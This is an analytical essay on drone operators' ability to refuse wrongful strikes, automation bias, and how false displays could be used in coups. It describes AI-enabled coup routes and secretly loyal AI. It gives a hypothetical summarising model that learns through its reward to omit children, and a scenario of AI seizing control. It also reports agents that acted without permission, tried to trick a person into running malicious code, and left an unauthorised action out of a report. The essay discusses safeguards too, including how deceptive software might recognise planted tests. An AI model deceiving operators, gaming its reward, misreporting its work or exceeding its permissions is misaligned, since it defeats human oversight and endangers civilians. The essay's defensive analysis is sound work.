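In the best-known American case of a soldier intervening against his own side, the soldier saw the wrong for himself. On 16 March 1968, Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter low over My Lai, a Vietnamese village that US infantry were attacking. By his own account, the only enemy he saw all day was one armed man. Everywhere he saw the bodies of small children, women and very old men.

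In *Hugh Thompson*, Thompson describes what happened when he called for help for the wounded. His crew marked an injured woman with smoke, and a captain walked up and shot her. Thompson later landed by a ditch full of bodies, some still moving, and asked a sergeant to help the people in it. The sergeant said he would help them out of their misery, which Thompson took for a joke. Soon after Thompson took off, his gunner saw the sergeant firing into the ditch.

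Thompson later landed near a bunker where civilians were hiding and told the American soldiers to hold their position. He persuaded a gunship pilot to fly the nine or ten people out in two trips. According to a crew member's account in Probasco and Jang (2025, *Military AI*), Thompson told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on him or the civilians.

Nobody had ordered Thompson to attack the villagers, so he was intervening rather than refusing in the sense used here. The stages were the same, though, because he could see the wrong, noticed it and acted. His case could be read as supporting the view that people resist only when the picture looks wrong.

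But what he saw from the air had more than one possible explanation. He considered whether artillery had killed the people in the ditch, but rejected this because he believed every house in Vietnam had a bunker where people would have sheltered. He also rejected the idea that a shell had caught them as they fled. The only explanation left was that soldiers had marched them into the ditch and murdered them. His conclusion depended on knowing how villagers behaved under shelling, and on what the soldiers had done when he asked them for help.

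A drone crew could know about the bunkers, but it couldn't land, question a sergeant, or send someone into the ditch, as Thompson did when his crew chief brought out a living child. It also couldn't check the video against the view through a window.

Other pilots and crewmen who had flown over the village confirmed Thompson's report and put the dead at over 100, according to *Reports of the Incident*, Digital History's summary of the Army's inquiry. This was better corroboration than five people watching one feed would provide, because the witnesses had looked with their own eyes from different positions, and no single fault in a camera or program could have misled them all.

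The report had been toned down by the time it went up the chain of command to two generals, who seem to have connected it with an earlier claim of 20 to 28 accidental deaths. Probasco and Jang put the actual number of dead between 175 and 500. A colonel ordered troops back to the village to establish how many had died and how, but the division commander cancelled the order. Even excellent evidence had limited effect once it depended on officers who had reasons not to pass it on. Thompson also suffered greatly for acting. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee tried to have him court-martialled, and the Army waited 30 years to give him its highest award for bravery outside combat with an enemy.

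Probasco and Jang suggest that the aircraft overhead at a future My Lai may well be a drone. They imagine a "Thompson drone" that recognises unarmed civilians and warns the troops, although they say this is not possible today. The drone would act as a coach if soldiers could ignore its warning and as an enforcer if they could not. Such a drone could add a witness where there would otherwise be none. If it replaced a crew like Thompson's, however, the person best placed to see the killing would see it on a screen, with the limits of any display.

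### Doubting a machine that is usually right

A fact gives an operator reason to doubt the machine if it is more likely when the machine is wrong than when it is right. Operators can't reasonably refuse over every oddity, because odd things happen in lawful strikes too. Software might be mistaken in any strike, so that possibility alone gives no reason to refuse one strike over another.

How strong a reason the operator needs to refuse depends on the machine's accuracy and on what is at stake. If killing the wrong people is ten times as bad as letting a real target go, the operator should refuse once the odds that the target is wrong exceed 1 to 10.

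| How often the machine's target is right | Odds that it is wrong | Clue needed before refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 to 9 | None, because the odds are already too high |
| 95% | 1 to 19 | More than 1.9 times as likely if the target is wrong |
| 99% | 1 to 99 | More than 9.9 times as likely if the target is wrong |

If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a fairly weak clue that it is wrong is enough to justify refusing, even though the machine is still probably right. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the operator needs a much stronger clue. A short delay usually does less harm than letting the target go, so a weaker clue can justify waiting and looking again.

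Jovchevski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. In their view, an operator who followed a machine against contrary evidence cannot justify the decision just by saying that the machine has usually been reliable, and must give reasons that bear on the particular target. They accept that it can be rational to defer to a system that performs better than you do when people can't check the task, or can't check it in a reasonable time. The arithmetic partly supports deference, because past reliability sets the starting odds, but those odds don't settle the case once the operator has evidence about the target.

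The accuracy figure also has to fit the situation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but defers to software that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data include too few people with such incomes, so the software's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this case. A drone crew is in the same position if it is watching a town at night and knows that the developers trained the detector on desert footage.

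Philosophers call a fact that weakens the case for a belief a *defeater*. A rebutting defeater supports a conflicting conclusion, as when the box is labelled "armed person" but the video shows the man digging with a spade. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the evidence behind the machine's answer, as when the target's file relies on a seven-year-old photograph. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they show the operator contrary evidence.

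That seems right when the display is basically accurate. But if the image is false and everything else on the screen agrees with it, the display contains no evidence against the target. The operator may then have only undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the display's reliability. For example, the file may not record where the image came from, or the feed may have dropped out and come back just before the truck appeared. These facts don't show that the image of the truck is false, and they also occur in lawful strikes. Their weight depends on how much more often they occur in wrongful strikes, which an operator who knows only the current mission can't estimate.

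## Could an AI system or a small group use false displays to obtain strikes that operators would refuse?

No public evidence shows that anyone has used a false display to obtain a strike from an operator who would otherwise have refused. But the strike on the school in Minab shows that a false record can lead trained staff to approve a terrible strike even when nobody means to deceive them. Any account of how deliberate deception would work is speculation, because the available evidence covers only how soldiers behave when commanders lie to them about their mission and whether AI agents act without permission and mislead people about it.

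### Why a plotter needs soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs very few armed people to obey, but needs nearly all the others to stay out of the way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Capozza's *When Coups Win* puts the success rate of coups near one-half and models them as a contest in which extra people help only if they bring arms, command or proximity.

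Small forces can win a coup because the rest of the army lets them. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this by arguing that troops can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Plotters therefore try to make the outcome look settled. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says they do this by seizing the main television and radio stations and shutting down the rest. A unit that openly refuses to take part withholds its own guns and also shows other units that the outcome is still undecided.

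Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the report for Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy, argue that AI could remove this limit. Even dictators depend on other people today, and soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. Competition between armed forces will push them to replace soldiers with autonomous machines. Somebody could make those machines loyal to one person, either openly or in secret, and that person would then need no human support. The report describes four ways to get such a force:

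- A leader has the army's machines built to put his orders above the law.
- A developer hides a secret loyalty in them.
- An attacker hacks them.
- Somebody secretly builds a separate robot force.

All four assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber attack. The first three also assume that armies have already widely deployed fully autonomous weapons.

In each of these cases, there is no longer an operator to refuse. Where operators remain, a plotter could instead deceive them, which Forethought treats as a supporting tactic. Its report says that secretly loyal AI systems could give a plotter's opponents misleading technical and strategic advice. Its discussion of conventional coups also covers misleading military personnel through AI advice and communications, and an appendix warns that people could instruct AI systems to mislead those they deal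 with. Extending these concerns to the displays drone crews see is speculative.

### Turkey, 15 July 2016

Even without software, commanders have deceived soldiers into joining a coup. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government. At least 250 people died across the country, according to Dawn. Qantara's *Turkey sentences 72 defendants to life in coup bridge trial* reports 34 deaths on a bridge over the Bosporus in Istanbul.

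Many soldiers in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt later said they hadn't known it was a coup. *Turkish soldiers deny involvement in coup plot, told it was a 'drill'* (Chappell, 2016) relays a Hürriyet newspaper report that soldiers at Istanbul's Atatürk Airport believed they were on an exercise until people climbed onto their tanks. *‘Deceived’ soldiers recall failed coup night* (Kaya and Can) reports similar testimony from two privates who went to the bridge. One of them said the story changed during the night, when a senior officer told them about a bomb threat. In Ankara, a soldier named Kahraman testified that his commander gave 48 men ammunition and told them there had been a terrorist attack. He said people outside the barracks applauded as they left, which convinced them the mission was real.

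A cadet's account in Small Wars Journal suggests that some cadets suspected little. He was sorry when the buses to the supposed exercise filled up before he could board. Another cadet swapped places in the queue to get a seat and ended up in prison, while the cadet who gave up his place stayed free.

These men had an obvious reason to lie, because they faced long prison sentences. Kaya and Can's report also suited the government, which blamed the coup on a group of commanders it calls terrorists. Even so, the basic claim is well supported. Outlets on both sides of Turkish politics have reported it, and courts have accepted it in several cases:

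- In Istanbul's first verdict on the coup, a court acquitted 23 conscripts sent to the governor's office because they had not intended to commit the crime, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court acquits 23 conscripts present during July 2016 coup attempt*.
- In 2022 the top appeals court overturned the sentences of 116 air force cadets, as reported in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Military cadets did not know a coup attempt was unfolding*.
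- The same court overturned the life sentences of 14 privates and recommended acquitting them.

Other defendants had less success. The bridge trial ended in 2018 with 72 life sentences, 44 of them for cadets. According to Turkish Minute, the court released 12 privates at a retrial in 2023 but imprisoned some people it had acquitted. It also reported that the 44 cadets were still in jail. The verdicts therefore don't show how many soldiers on the streets that night believed the cover story.

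The soldiers reacted differently when they learned the truth. Kahraman said that other citizens attacked his group and told them they were doing wrong, and that the group then went back to barracks. According to the ruling described in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top appeals court overturns prison sentences of privates*, the 14 privates stopped following orders once they understood and would not shoot at civilians. They fired into the air because their commanders kept insisting.

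On the bridge, some soldiers did fire on the crowd. One of the privates quoted by Kaya and Can said that they held back until a major threatened to shoot them if they didn't. Daily Sabah's *Turkish court sentences 84 to life for actions on Bosporus bridge* (2018) reports that security cameras filmed two officers standing behind a line of troops who knelt and shot at civilians. (Daily Sabah supports the government, but the video is harder to dispute than the testimony.)

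The Turkish officers lied about the purpose of the mission, but they could not control what their soldiers saw. The soldiers learned the truth from people who swore at them and climbed on their tanks. People at the scene of a drone strike cannot confront the crew in this way. A plotter could tell the crew that it was stopping terrorists and then show it false images that seemed to confirm this. However, a plotter would find it harder to force a crew to fire after it discovered the lie, because this would take an armed accomplice in every control room.

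### What the deception would require

To use deceived crews in a coup, a plotter would need all of the following at once.

1. *Control of the software between the sensor and the screen.* This is hard for live video. A false database entry is much easier, and one was enough at Minab.
2. *A plausible order.* Even with a convincing picture, a crew told to hit a building in its own capital would want to know why. The bombing story worked in Turkey partly because the country had suffered several real bombings that year.
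3. *Closed outside channels.* Phone calls, news, radio traffic and colleagues must not reveal the truth before the crew fires.
4. *Enough armed vehicles within range.* Drones on the other side of the world are no use for taking a capital, and moving and arming them involves many other people. A country fighting on its own territory already has them nearby.
5. *A result that lasts once the truth is known.* Drones can kill people, but they can't hold a ministry or read out a proclamation. Deceived crews aren't supporters either, and many would turn against the plotter as soon as they found out.

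If each of the five conditions has a 50 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the overall chance depends on who the plotter is. A head of state already has authority over orders, and perhaps over military networks and the contractors who maintain them, so several of the conditions may already be met. A rogue colonel would have to create most of them. Forethought likewise expects heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies to be the most likely plotters.

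A plotter with a smaller aim, such as killing one rival, would need only one crew and one believable order. Discovering the deception the next day would not undo the killing.

A plotter could also use a false display to stop loyal crews from acting. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it would be enough if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. Human operators could also stay idle, because a crew has no reason to intervene if software has left the plotter's troops off its display.

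Davidson also describes a traditional coup tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer may take the others' silence as consent. A shared military map that showed other units already siding with the plotters could have the same effect on people who never meet. This seems a more realistic danger than deceived crews firing on a capital, because nobody has to be tricked into killing anyone.

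### Would the deception hold?

Crews talk to each other and many of their members own phones, so a large deception would have many chances to fail. If each crew independently has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the truth and raising the alarm in time, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent with 20 crews and 14 per cent with three. However, staff in secure control rooms often have to leave their phones outside, which makes a Reaper crew harder to reach than a Ukrainian pilot in a basement near the front.

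A plotter would also have to deceive or recruit people in each of the several organisations that handle the data. This is a real obstacle today, when different companies build the sensors, aircraft and display software, but it is weaker when these organisations all rely on one feed. Forethought worries that most military AI systems could one day come from a single AI project and share its vulnerabilities. Maven's rapid spread is a modest step in that direction, although its users can still draw on other systems.

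The first wrongful strike might not expose the plot soon enough to put every other crew on guard. After Minab, some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours whose missiles had hit the school, but the official findings are still unpublished. A strike on a government building at home would have far more witnesses, so the public would probably learn of it within minutes, but they might not learn who had ordered it, or why, until much later.

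A coup may need only hours, which is the main reply to all three objections. The Turkish attempt was over by morning. In a plot that short, the deception doesn't have to survive an investigation, and a warning helps only the crews that haven't yet fired. However, those hours also gave Erdoğan time to call civilians onto the streets, and those who came confronted the troops. Singh calls the attempt a textbook failure because the plotters never gained the control of broadcasting that makes a coup look inevitable. Speed helps plotters only if other people stay confused about events for those few hours.

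The last objection is that full autonomy would be simpler, because a plotter with a loyal robot army would not have to fool crews or fear discovery. In the long run this is probably right, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concentrate on that route. But armies don't yet have such a force, whereas people at screens authorise strikes every day. Deception could therefore become possible earlier, and it would matter mainly while software prepares the decision and a person still makes it.

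Ordinary lying is simpler still, as the Turkish officers showed. A false display is worth the effort only if operators would otherwise see through the lie, which is most likely when they can study a target on video for hours. Together, the objections make a coup by deceived drone crews look unlikely with current systems, mainly because of the fourth and fifth conditions, but they do much less to rule out a single disguised killing.

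### An altered picture that nobody ordered

A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could alter what an operator sees without any human conspirator. That would remove one of the best protections against conspiracies, the chance that a participant will confess or keep an incriminating email. But an AI system has no rank, so it can't just give an order. It would have to work through outputs people already accept from it, such as target lists and summaries.

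An AI system could mislead operators into approving strikes they would otherwise refuse without having any plan to do so. Suppose a contractor trains software to write target summaries and rewards it whenever a reviewer approves the target. Reviewers approve 95 per cent of targets when the summary doesn't mention children and 40 per cent when it does. Leaving out children who are present then results in 55 more approvals per hundred summaries, so training will favour the omission unless something else penalises it. Nobody has reported this in a military system. If it happened, the contractor might see only a rising approval rate and mistake it for better targeting.

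In a more ambitious version, an AI system deceives people to gain power for itself. This could overlap with a human coup. On AXRP, Davidson describes a president who gives control of a robot army to AI that he wrongly believes is loyal to him. The coup succeeds, but he has prepared the way for the AI to take over. The same could happen on a smaller scale to a plotter who asks an AI system to falsify displays, since he would then depend on the system to tell him what the crews were seeing.

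The cause makes no difference to the operator, because a picture without the children looks the same whether a plotter, a badly designed reward or a software bug removed them. It matters more to investigators, because they would look for a person with a motive, and there isn't one if the cause was the reward or the bug.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, agents from the two companies took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covers the same evaluation, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

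Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a separate case from OpenAI's own training. An internal research model needed test currency for a programming task and found some in an account it had no permission to use. Its recorded reasoning considered whether spending the currency was ethical and concluded that it was fine, because the funds were worthless and effectively abandoned. The model then spent them and left their source out of its final report. The currency had no monetary value, so the harm was trivial. The omission is more relevant here, because the person reading the report had no sign that anything was missing.

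These cases are very different from controlling a military display. The agents were using ordinary software tools, and none of the reported actions involved drone video or a weapon. The OpenAI model was trying to finish the task it had been given, and nothing suggests that it had a larger plan. Trying to trick one person once is also much easier than keeping a false scene consistent for hours while a crew watches it and has other sensors. Military targeting systems run on restricted networks, which an outside agent would first have to enter.

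Misleading a reviewer would be easier with text than with video. A model of the same general kind has already helped write the intelligence summaries that Maven's users read. There is no evidence that it has deliberately misled any of them, but a model in that position wouldn't need to break into anything or generate any video to do so. It would only have to leave out a line, as OpenAI's model did in its report on 26 June. OpenAI discovered that case 91 days later, on 25 September.

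## What would give operators an independent check?

A drone operator with a false display needs another source of information to check it against. Most proposed safeguards only help the operator read the display better, which is useful against honest mistakes but doesn't solve this problem. Similarly, finding the missing line in the OpenAI model's report took another record, because nobody could have found it by reading the report more carefully.

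A useful assessment of any safeguard covers which failure it addresses, what evidence supports it, what drawbacks it has, and whether it still works when the display software can't be trusted. The table summarizes the first and last of these.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | If the display software is false |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed video | Wrong labels, omitted objects, invented detail | Works if the video reaches a separate screen by a separate route |
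| Second sensor or source | The same, plus faults and decoys that fool the first sensor | Works on the same condition |
| Judging before seeing the cue | Adopting the software's label without looking | Fails if the picture is false too |
| Confidence levels and explanations | Trusting weak output as much as strong output | Fails, because the same software produces them |
| Training | Misunderstanding what the software can do | Helps only if there is something else to check |
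| Planted test images | Inattention and rubber-stamping | Fails if the software can recognise the tests |
| Signed sensor data | Changes made after the sensor recorded the data | Works if a separate device checks the signature and shows the signed picture |
| Random audits | Repeated tampering | Works, but only after the strike |

### Unprocessed video and a second sensor

In practice, "unprocessed" means the video as it arrives, before any software on the ground sharpens it or draws on it. The evidence that seeing this video helps is indirect. Students in Warden and colleagues' experiment resisted a failed cue far more often when they had a picture to compare with the object, and the Australian trainees mostly ignored wrong labels on clear video. Neither experiment let participants choose between feeds, so they don't show how much a drone crew would gain.

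Raw video gives operators an independent check only if it bypasses the display program. A "raw video" button inside that program still relies on the program to show the unaltered feed. An independent version would split the signal at the receiver and send one copy to a plain monitor with its own decoder. This would cost little compared with a Reaper, and the crew could look at the monitor in the last minute before firing. It wouldn't show anything that software on the aircraft had already removed, and it wouldn't help someone approving a database entry like the one for the school in Minab, because there is no video to check.

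A second sensor or source catches more failures. The radar on the USS Sides and the Odessa webcams were such sources, and a recent satellite image would have been a sufficient check at Minab.

Buying the second source from a separate supplier reduces the chance of a shared fault, but by less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two companies' detectors probably share weaknesses in the same way if they were trained on similar pictures.

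If two sources each miss 10 per cent of wrong targets and their errors are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.7 per cent. That is nearly four times the rate for independent errors, but still much lower than the 10 per cent for one source alone.

A second source requires another aircraft or satellite pass and another link, and it means losing more targets. If each source fails to confirm 5 per cent of genuine targets and the rules require both to agree, the unit delays or drops almost 10 per cent of its lawful strikes. The unit also has to decide beforehand how to treat a disagreement, or the second source may be overruled, as the analysts were over Uruzgan.

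A second source also has to stay separate until it reaches a person. Adding a radar to the Maven Smart System gives the software more data, but the operator gains an independent channel only if someone can see the radar picture without going through Maven.

### Judging before the cue appears

The display could show the scene without marks for a few seconds, prompt the operator to identify what is there, and only then draw the box. The West Point cadets worked in this order and seldom adopted a wrong identification. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show that the order was the reason.

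*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested the idea more directly in a civilian setting. Its 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some designs forced people to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. However, people liked them least, and they mainly helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking.

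At ten seconds each, first judgements on the 12,000 objects a week that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify would take about 33 hours, less than one full-time job. They would also make the log more informative, because comparing the operator's first and final answers would show how often the software changed the operator's mind, and in which direction.

The method protects against a wrong label on an accurate image. It helps much less when the software has chosen which vehicle to show, and not at all when the vehicle isn't real.

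### Confidence levels and explanations

One proposal is to have the software show when its recommendation is uncertain. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 simulated missions. Each time, they had up to 25 seconds to pick the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot each one, and conditions such as rain along the route. A program called the Recommender proposed one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time.

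Sixty-seven of the students also saw the Recommender's confidence level. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. The other 64 saw no confidence level.

The confidence levels produced no overall benefit in accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did respond to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, the students became more suspicious of its advice in general without getting better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected more of both, took longer, and found the work harder.

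The design made a benefit hard to get, because advice that is 60 per cent likely to be right is still better than the alternative, so confidence alone never justified choosing the other vehicle. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots and icing, in which high-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 per cent. If the two were equally common, a pilot who always followed the advice would be right 57 per cent of the time, and one who did the opposite of the low-confidence advice would be right 82 per cent of the time.

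In strikes, unlike in both experiments, hitting a wrong target is much worse than passing up a right one. By the earlier calculation, an operator should refuse or look again even when the target is 90 per cent likely to be right, which is what "highly confident" meant here. A confidence level could therefore be useful for triggering a firm rule, such as "below 95 per cent, get a second source", even if it helps people little when they weigh it case by case.

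The same experiment also tested explanations. In half of the missions, bar graphs showed how the Recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had included. When the Recommender failed to account for rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive student could catch the error. Explanations made the students faster and more accurate, lowered their workload and raised their trust. But the improvement came from accepting good advice more often, as the students were no more likely to reject bad advice than they were without explanations.

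That is a clear success for choosing a vehicle, but refusing wrongful strikes depends on the other half of the improvement, which is rejecting bad advice more often. The paper cites earlier work by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people reject bad advice less often. Unlike an operator, the students also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, and they had no other task. And anyone who has tampered with the software can make it print whatever confidence level and explanation they want.

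### Training

Warning people that a machine can be wrong often fails to stop them from trusting it too much. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) describes experiments in which pilots trusted automated systems, such as engine-fire detectors, too much even after researchers had warned them that the systems could fail. In a civilian example from CSET, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016 and admitted becoming so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He knew that this was not a recommended use.

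Letting people experience an aid's failures seems to work better than warning them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a decision aid in a simulated process plant and exposed some of them to its rare failures during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. Kahn and colleagues suggest from the West Point results that military education may help too.

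CSET recommends qualification standards for users and says organisations should review their procedures whenever the technology changes. Its comparison of the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis supports the second recommendation, because the Navy built its training and doctrine around the human rather than the machine. CSET adds that mishaps are still possible with the Navy's approach, especially under stress. The USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had an Aegis crew.

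All of this takes instructor time and simulator hours, a small expense by military standards. But a trained operator who suspects the display is wrong still needs an independent source to check it against. Without one, training against automation bias can produce the general suspicion seen in the confidence experiment, and operators would hesitate over lawful strikes as well as wrongful ones.

### Planted test images

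Airports can use threat image projection to check whether screeners are really looking. Many X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real bag. The machine then shows the screener that the image was a test and whether they caught it.

Planting images counters people's tendency to overlook rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that laboratory volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A later study by Wolfe and others found a similar effect in newly trained American airport screeners. Planted images raise the number of targets that a screener sees in a shift, and the feedback keeps the screener searching carefully.

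It is less clear that planted images improve the detection of real threats. The American airport security agency was already using them in 2015, when undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Those attempts also tested body scanners and pat-downs, so they don't measure X-ray screening alone. But a screener can do well on images from a stored library and still miss a real threat that someone has cleverly hidden.

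An armed force could plant bad nominations in the same way, such as a school with an outdated military label or an ambulance in a box marked "truck". The software would withdraw each test before any weapon could launch. The unit could then measure directly how often its reviewers refuse targets they should refuse, and so judge how far to trust their approvals. This would take time, though, because someone who reviews 200 nominations a week, 2 per cent of them planted, needs five weeks to see 20 tests. If that person catches 16, the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 56 to 94 per cent.

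Planting tests carries two risks that are smaller at airports. First, an operator might dismiss a child in the frame as probably a test and carry on, which must never happen. Second, a system that can insert tests into live imagery could also be used to deceive the operator. It would be safer to plant tests in the approval list and in recorded video than in a live feed, and to have someone other than the display's supplier run them. Software designed to deceive the operator would work correctly during the tests if it could recognise them.

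### Sensor data signed at capture

A camera can carry a secret key in a protected chip. For each piece of video, it computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an intruder changes even one pixel, the hash changes and the check fails. Such signatures would have dealt with the American officer's worry about altered Predator video.

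Signing the video adds a negligible amount of data. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so signing 30 frames a second adds about 15,000 bits a second, or 0.3 per cent of the capacity of a link that carries 5 million bits a second. Managing the keys is harder, because every camera needs one and somebody has to cancel the keys of drones that the enemy captures. The camera must sign the compressed video it transmits, because if it signed the original pixels, every genuine frame would fail the check after compression.

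A valid signature proves where the data came from, but not that the picture on the screen represents them faithfully. The operator sees *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the camera's data and *f* is everything the software did to them afterwards, including stabilising, sharpening, adding boxes and leaving things out. Even harmless processing changes the data, so the camera's signature no longer matches. The display software could sign *y* with its own key, but that signature would prove only that the software produced *y*, and it would be valid even if *f* had removed a child from the picture.

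There are two ways around this. The simpler one is to check the signature on a separate device and show the signed video there. This is the plain monitor described above, with added protection against tampering in transit. The device needs to be separate because a display program that checked the signature itself could show a green tick even if the signature was invalid. The other way is to have a second program apply the declared steps to the signed video and compare the result with the screen. Cryptographers have also built proofs that a picture resulted from an approved edit, such as a crop. These proofs show only that the edit ran as declared, so they would not reveal that a declared sharpening network had added a rifle that wasn't there.

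A valid signature also doesn't prove that video is current or shows what it appears to show. An attacker could replay old signed footage, as Stuxnet replayed old sensor readings, unless each segment includes a time and a running number. A camera will also sign video of a decoy, such as a wooden rocket launcher. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken.

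### Comparing the display with the recording

The last safeguard is a random audit of completed missions. Suppose an inspector picks 5 per cent of missions at random and compares the video recorded at the sensor with what appeared on the operator's screen. The audit has only a 5 per cent chance of catching the tampering if one mission is affected, but about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case if 60 are (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

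| Missions with tampering | Chance that the audit picks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 60 | 95% |

An inspector can pick a tampered mission and still miss the tampering. Every display differs from the recording in legitimate ways, so the inspector has to tell a missing person from a trimmed edge. If that succeeds half the time, the chance of catching 60 cases falls to 78 per cent. Missions have to be selected after they end and out of the suppliers' reach. A separate recorder also has to capture the screen, because otherwise the evidence would come from the software under inspection.

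So the audit protects better against faults the software learned in training than against a plotter. Software that had learned to leave children out of its summaries would do so repeatedly, and an inspector who compared summaries with recordings would soon notice. Someone who wants to kill a single rival has a 95 per cent chance that the strike won't be selected, and even if the audit catches him, the rival will already be dead. Auditing every strike in a sensitive category, such as those on the country's own territory, would guarantee selection in the cases a plotter cares about most.

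The cost is bearable. Five per cent of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran is 650, or about 17 a day.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Their controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give clear feedback on the system's status. Their technologies and data sources must be, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

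The directive's wording about data sources comes closest to requiring an independent check. But an audit of the records a month after firing would satisfy it, so it doesn't give the operator anything to look at beforehand. The directive's policy section doesn't mention automation bias.

The directive is also limited in scope. It covers remotely operated armed platforms but excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which probably leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The same article reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Just Security described the update as pending that summer. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon has since issued it,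 so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

Other American policy is moving towards more automation. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* relays another passage that cautions the military against depending too heavily on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

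The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI proposes training as the remedy for automation bias. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits well enough to make informed judgements and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it isn't legally binding.

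The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons went a little further. In its provisional text of May 2025, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it told states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The group's final 2026 report sets out "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The final wording on automation bias may differ from the provisional text.

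No treaty has come of it so far. Governments met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, and InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The governments agreed to hold new talks aimed at rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be binding. The process needs the consent of all 128 member states.

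None of these provisions requires operators to have access to information from outside the software. A government could meet all of their requirements on automation bias with a training course. British and NATO policies are similarly general. The Cove quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Even modest duties need someone to carry them out. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten officials from ten different Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach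 those principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

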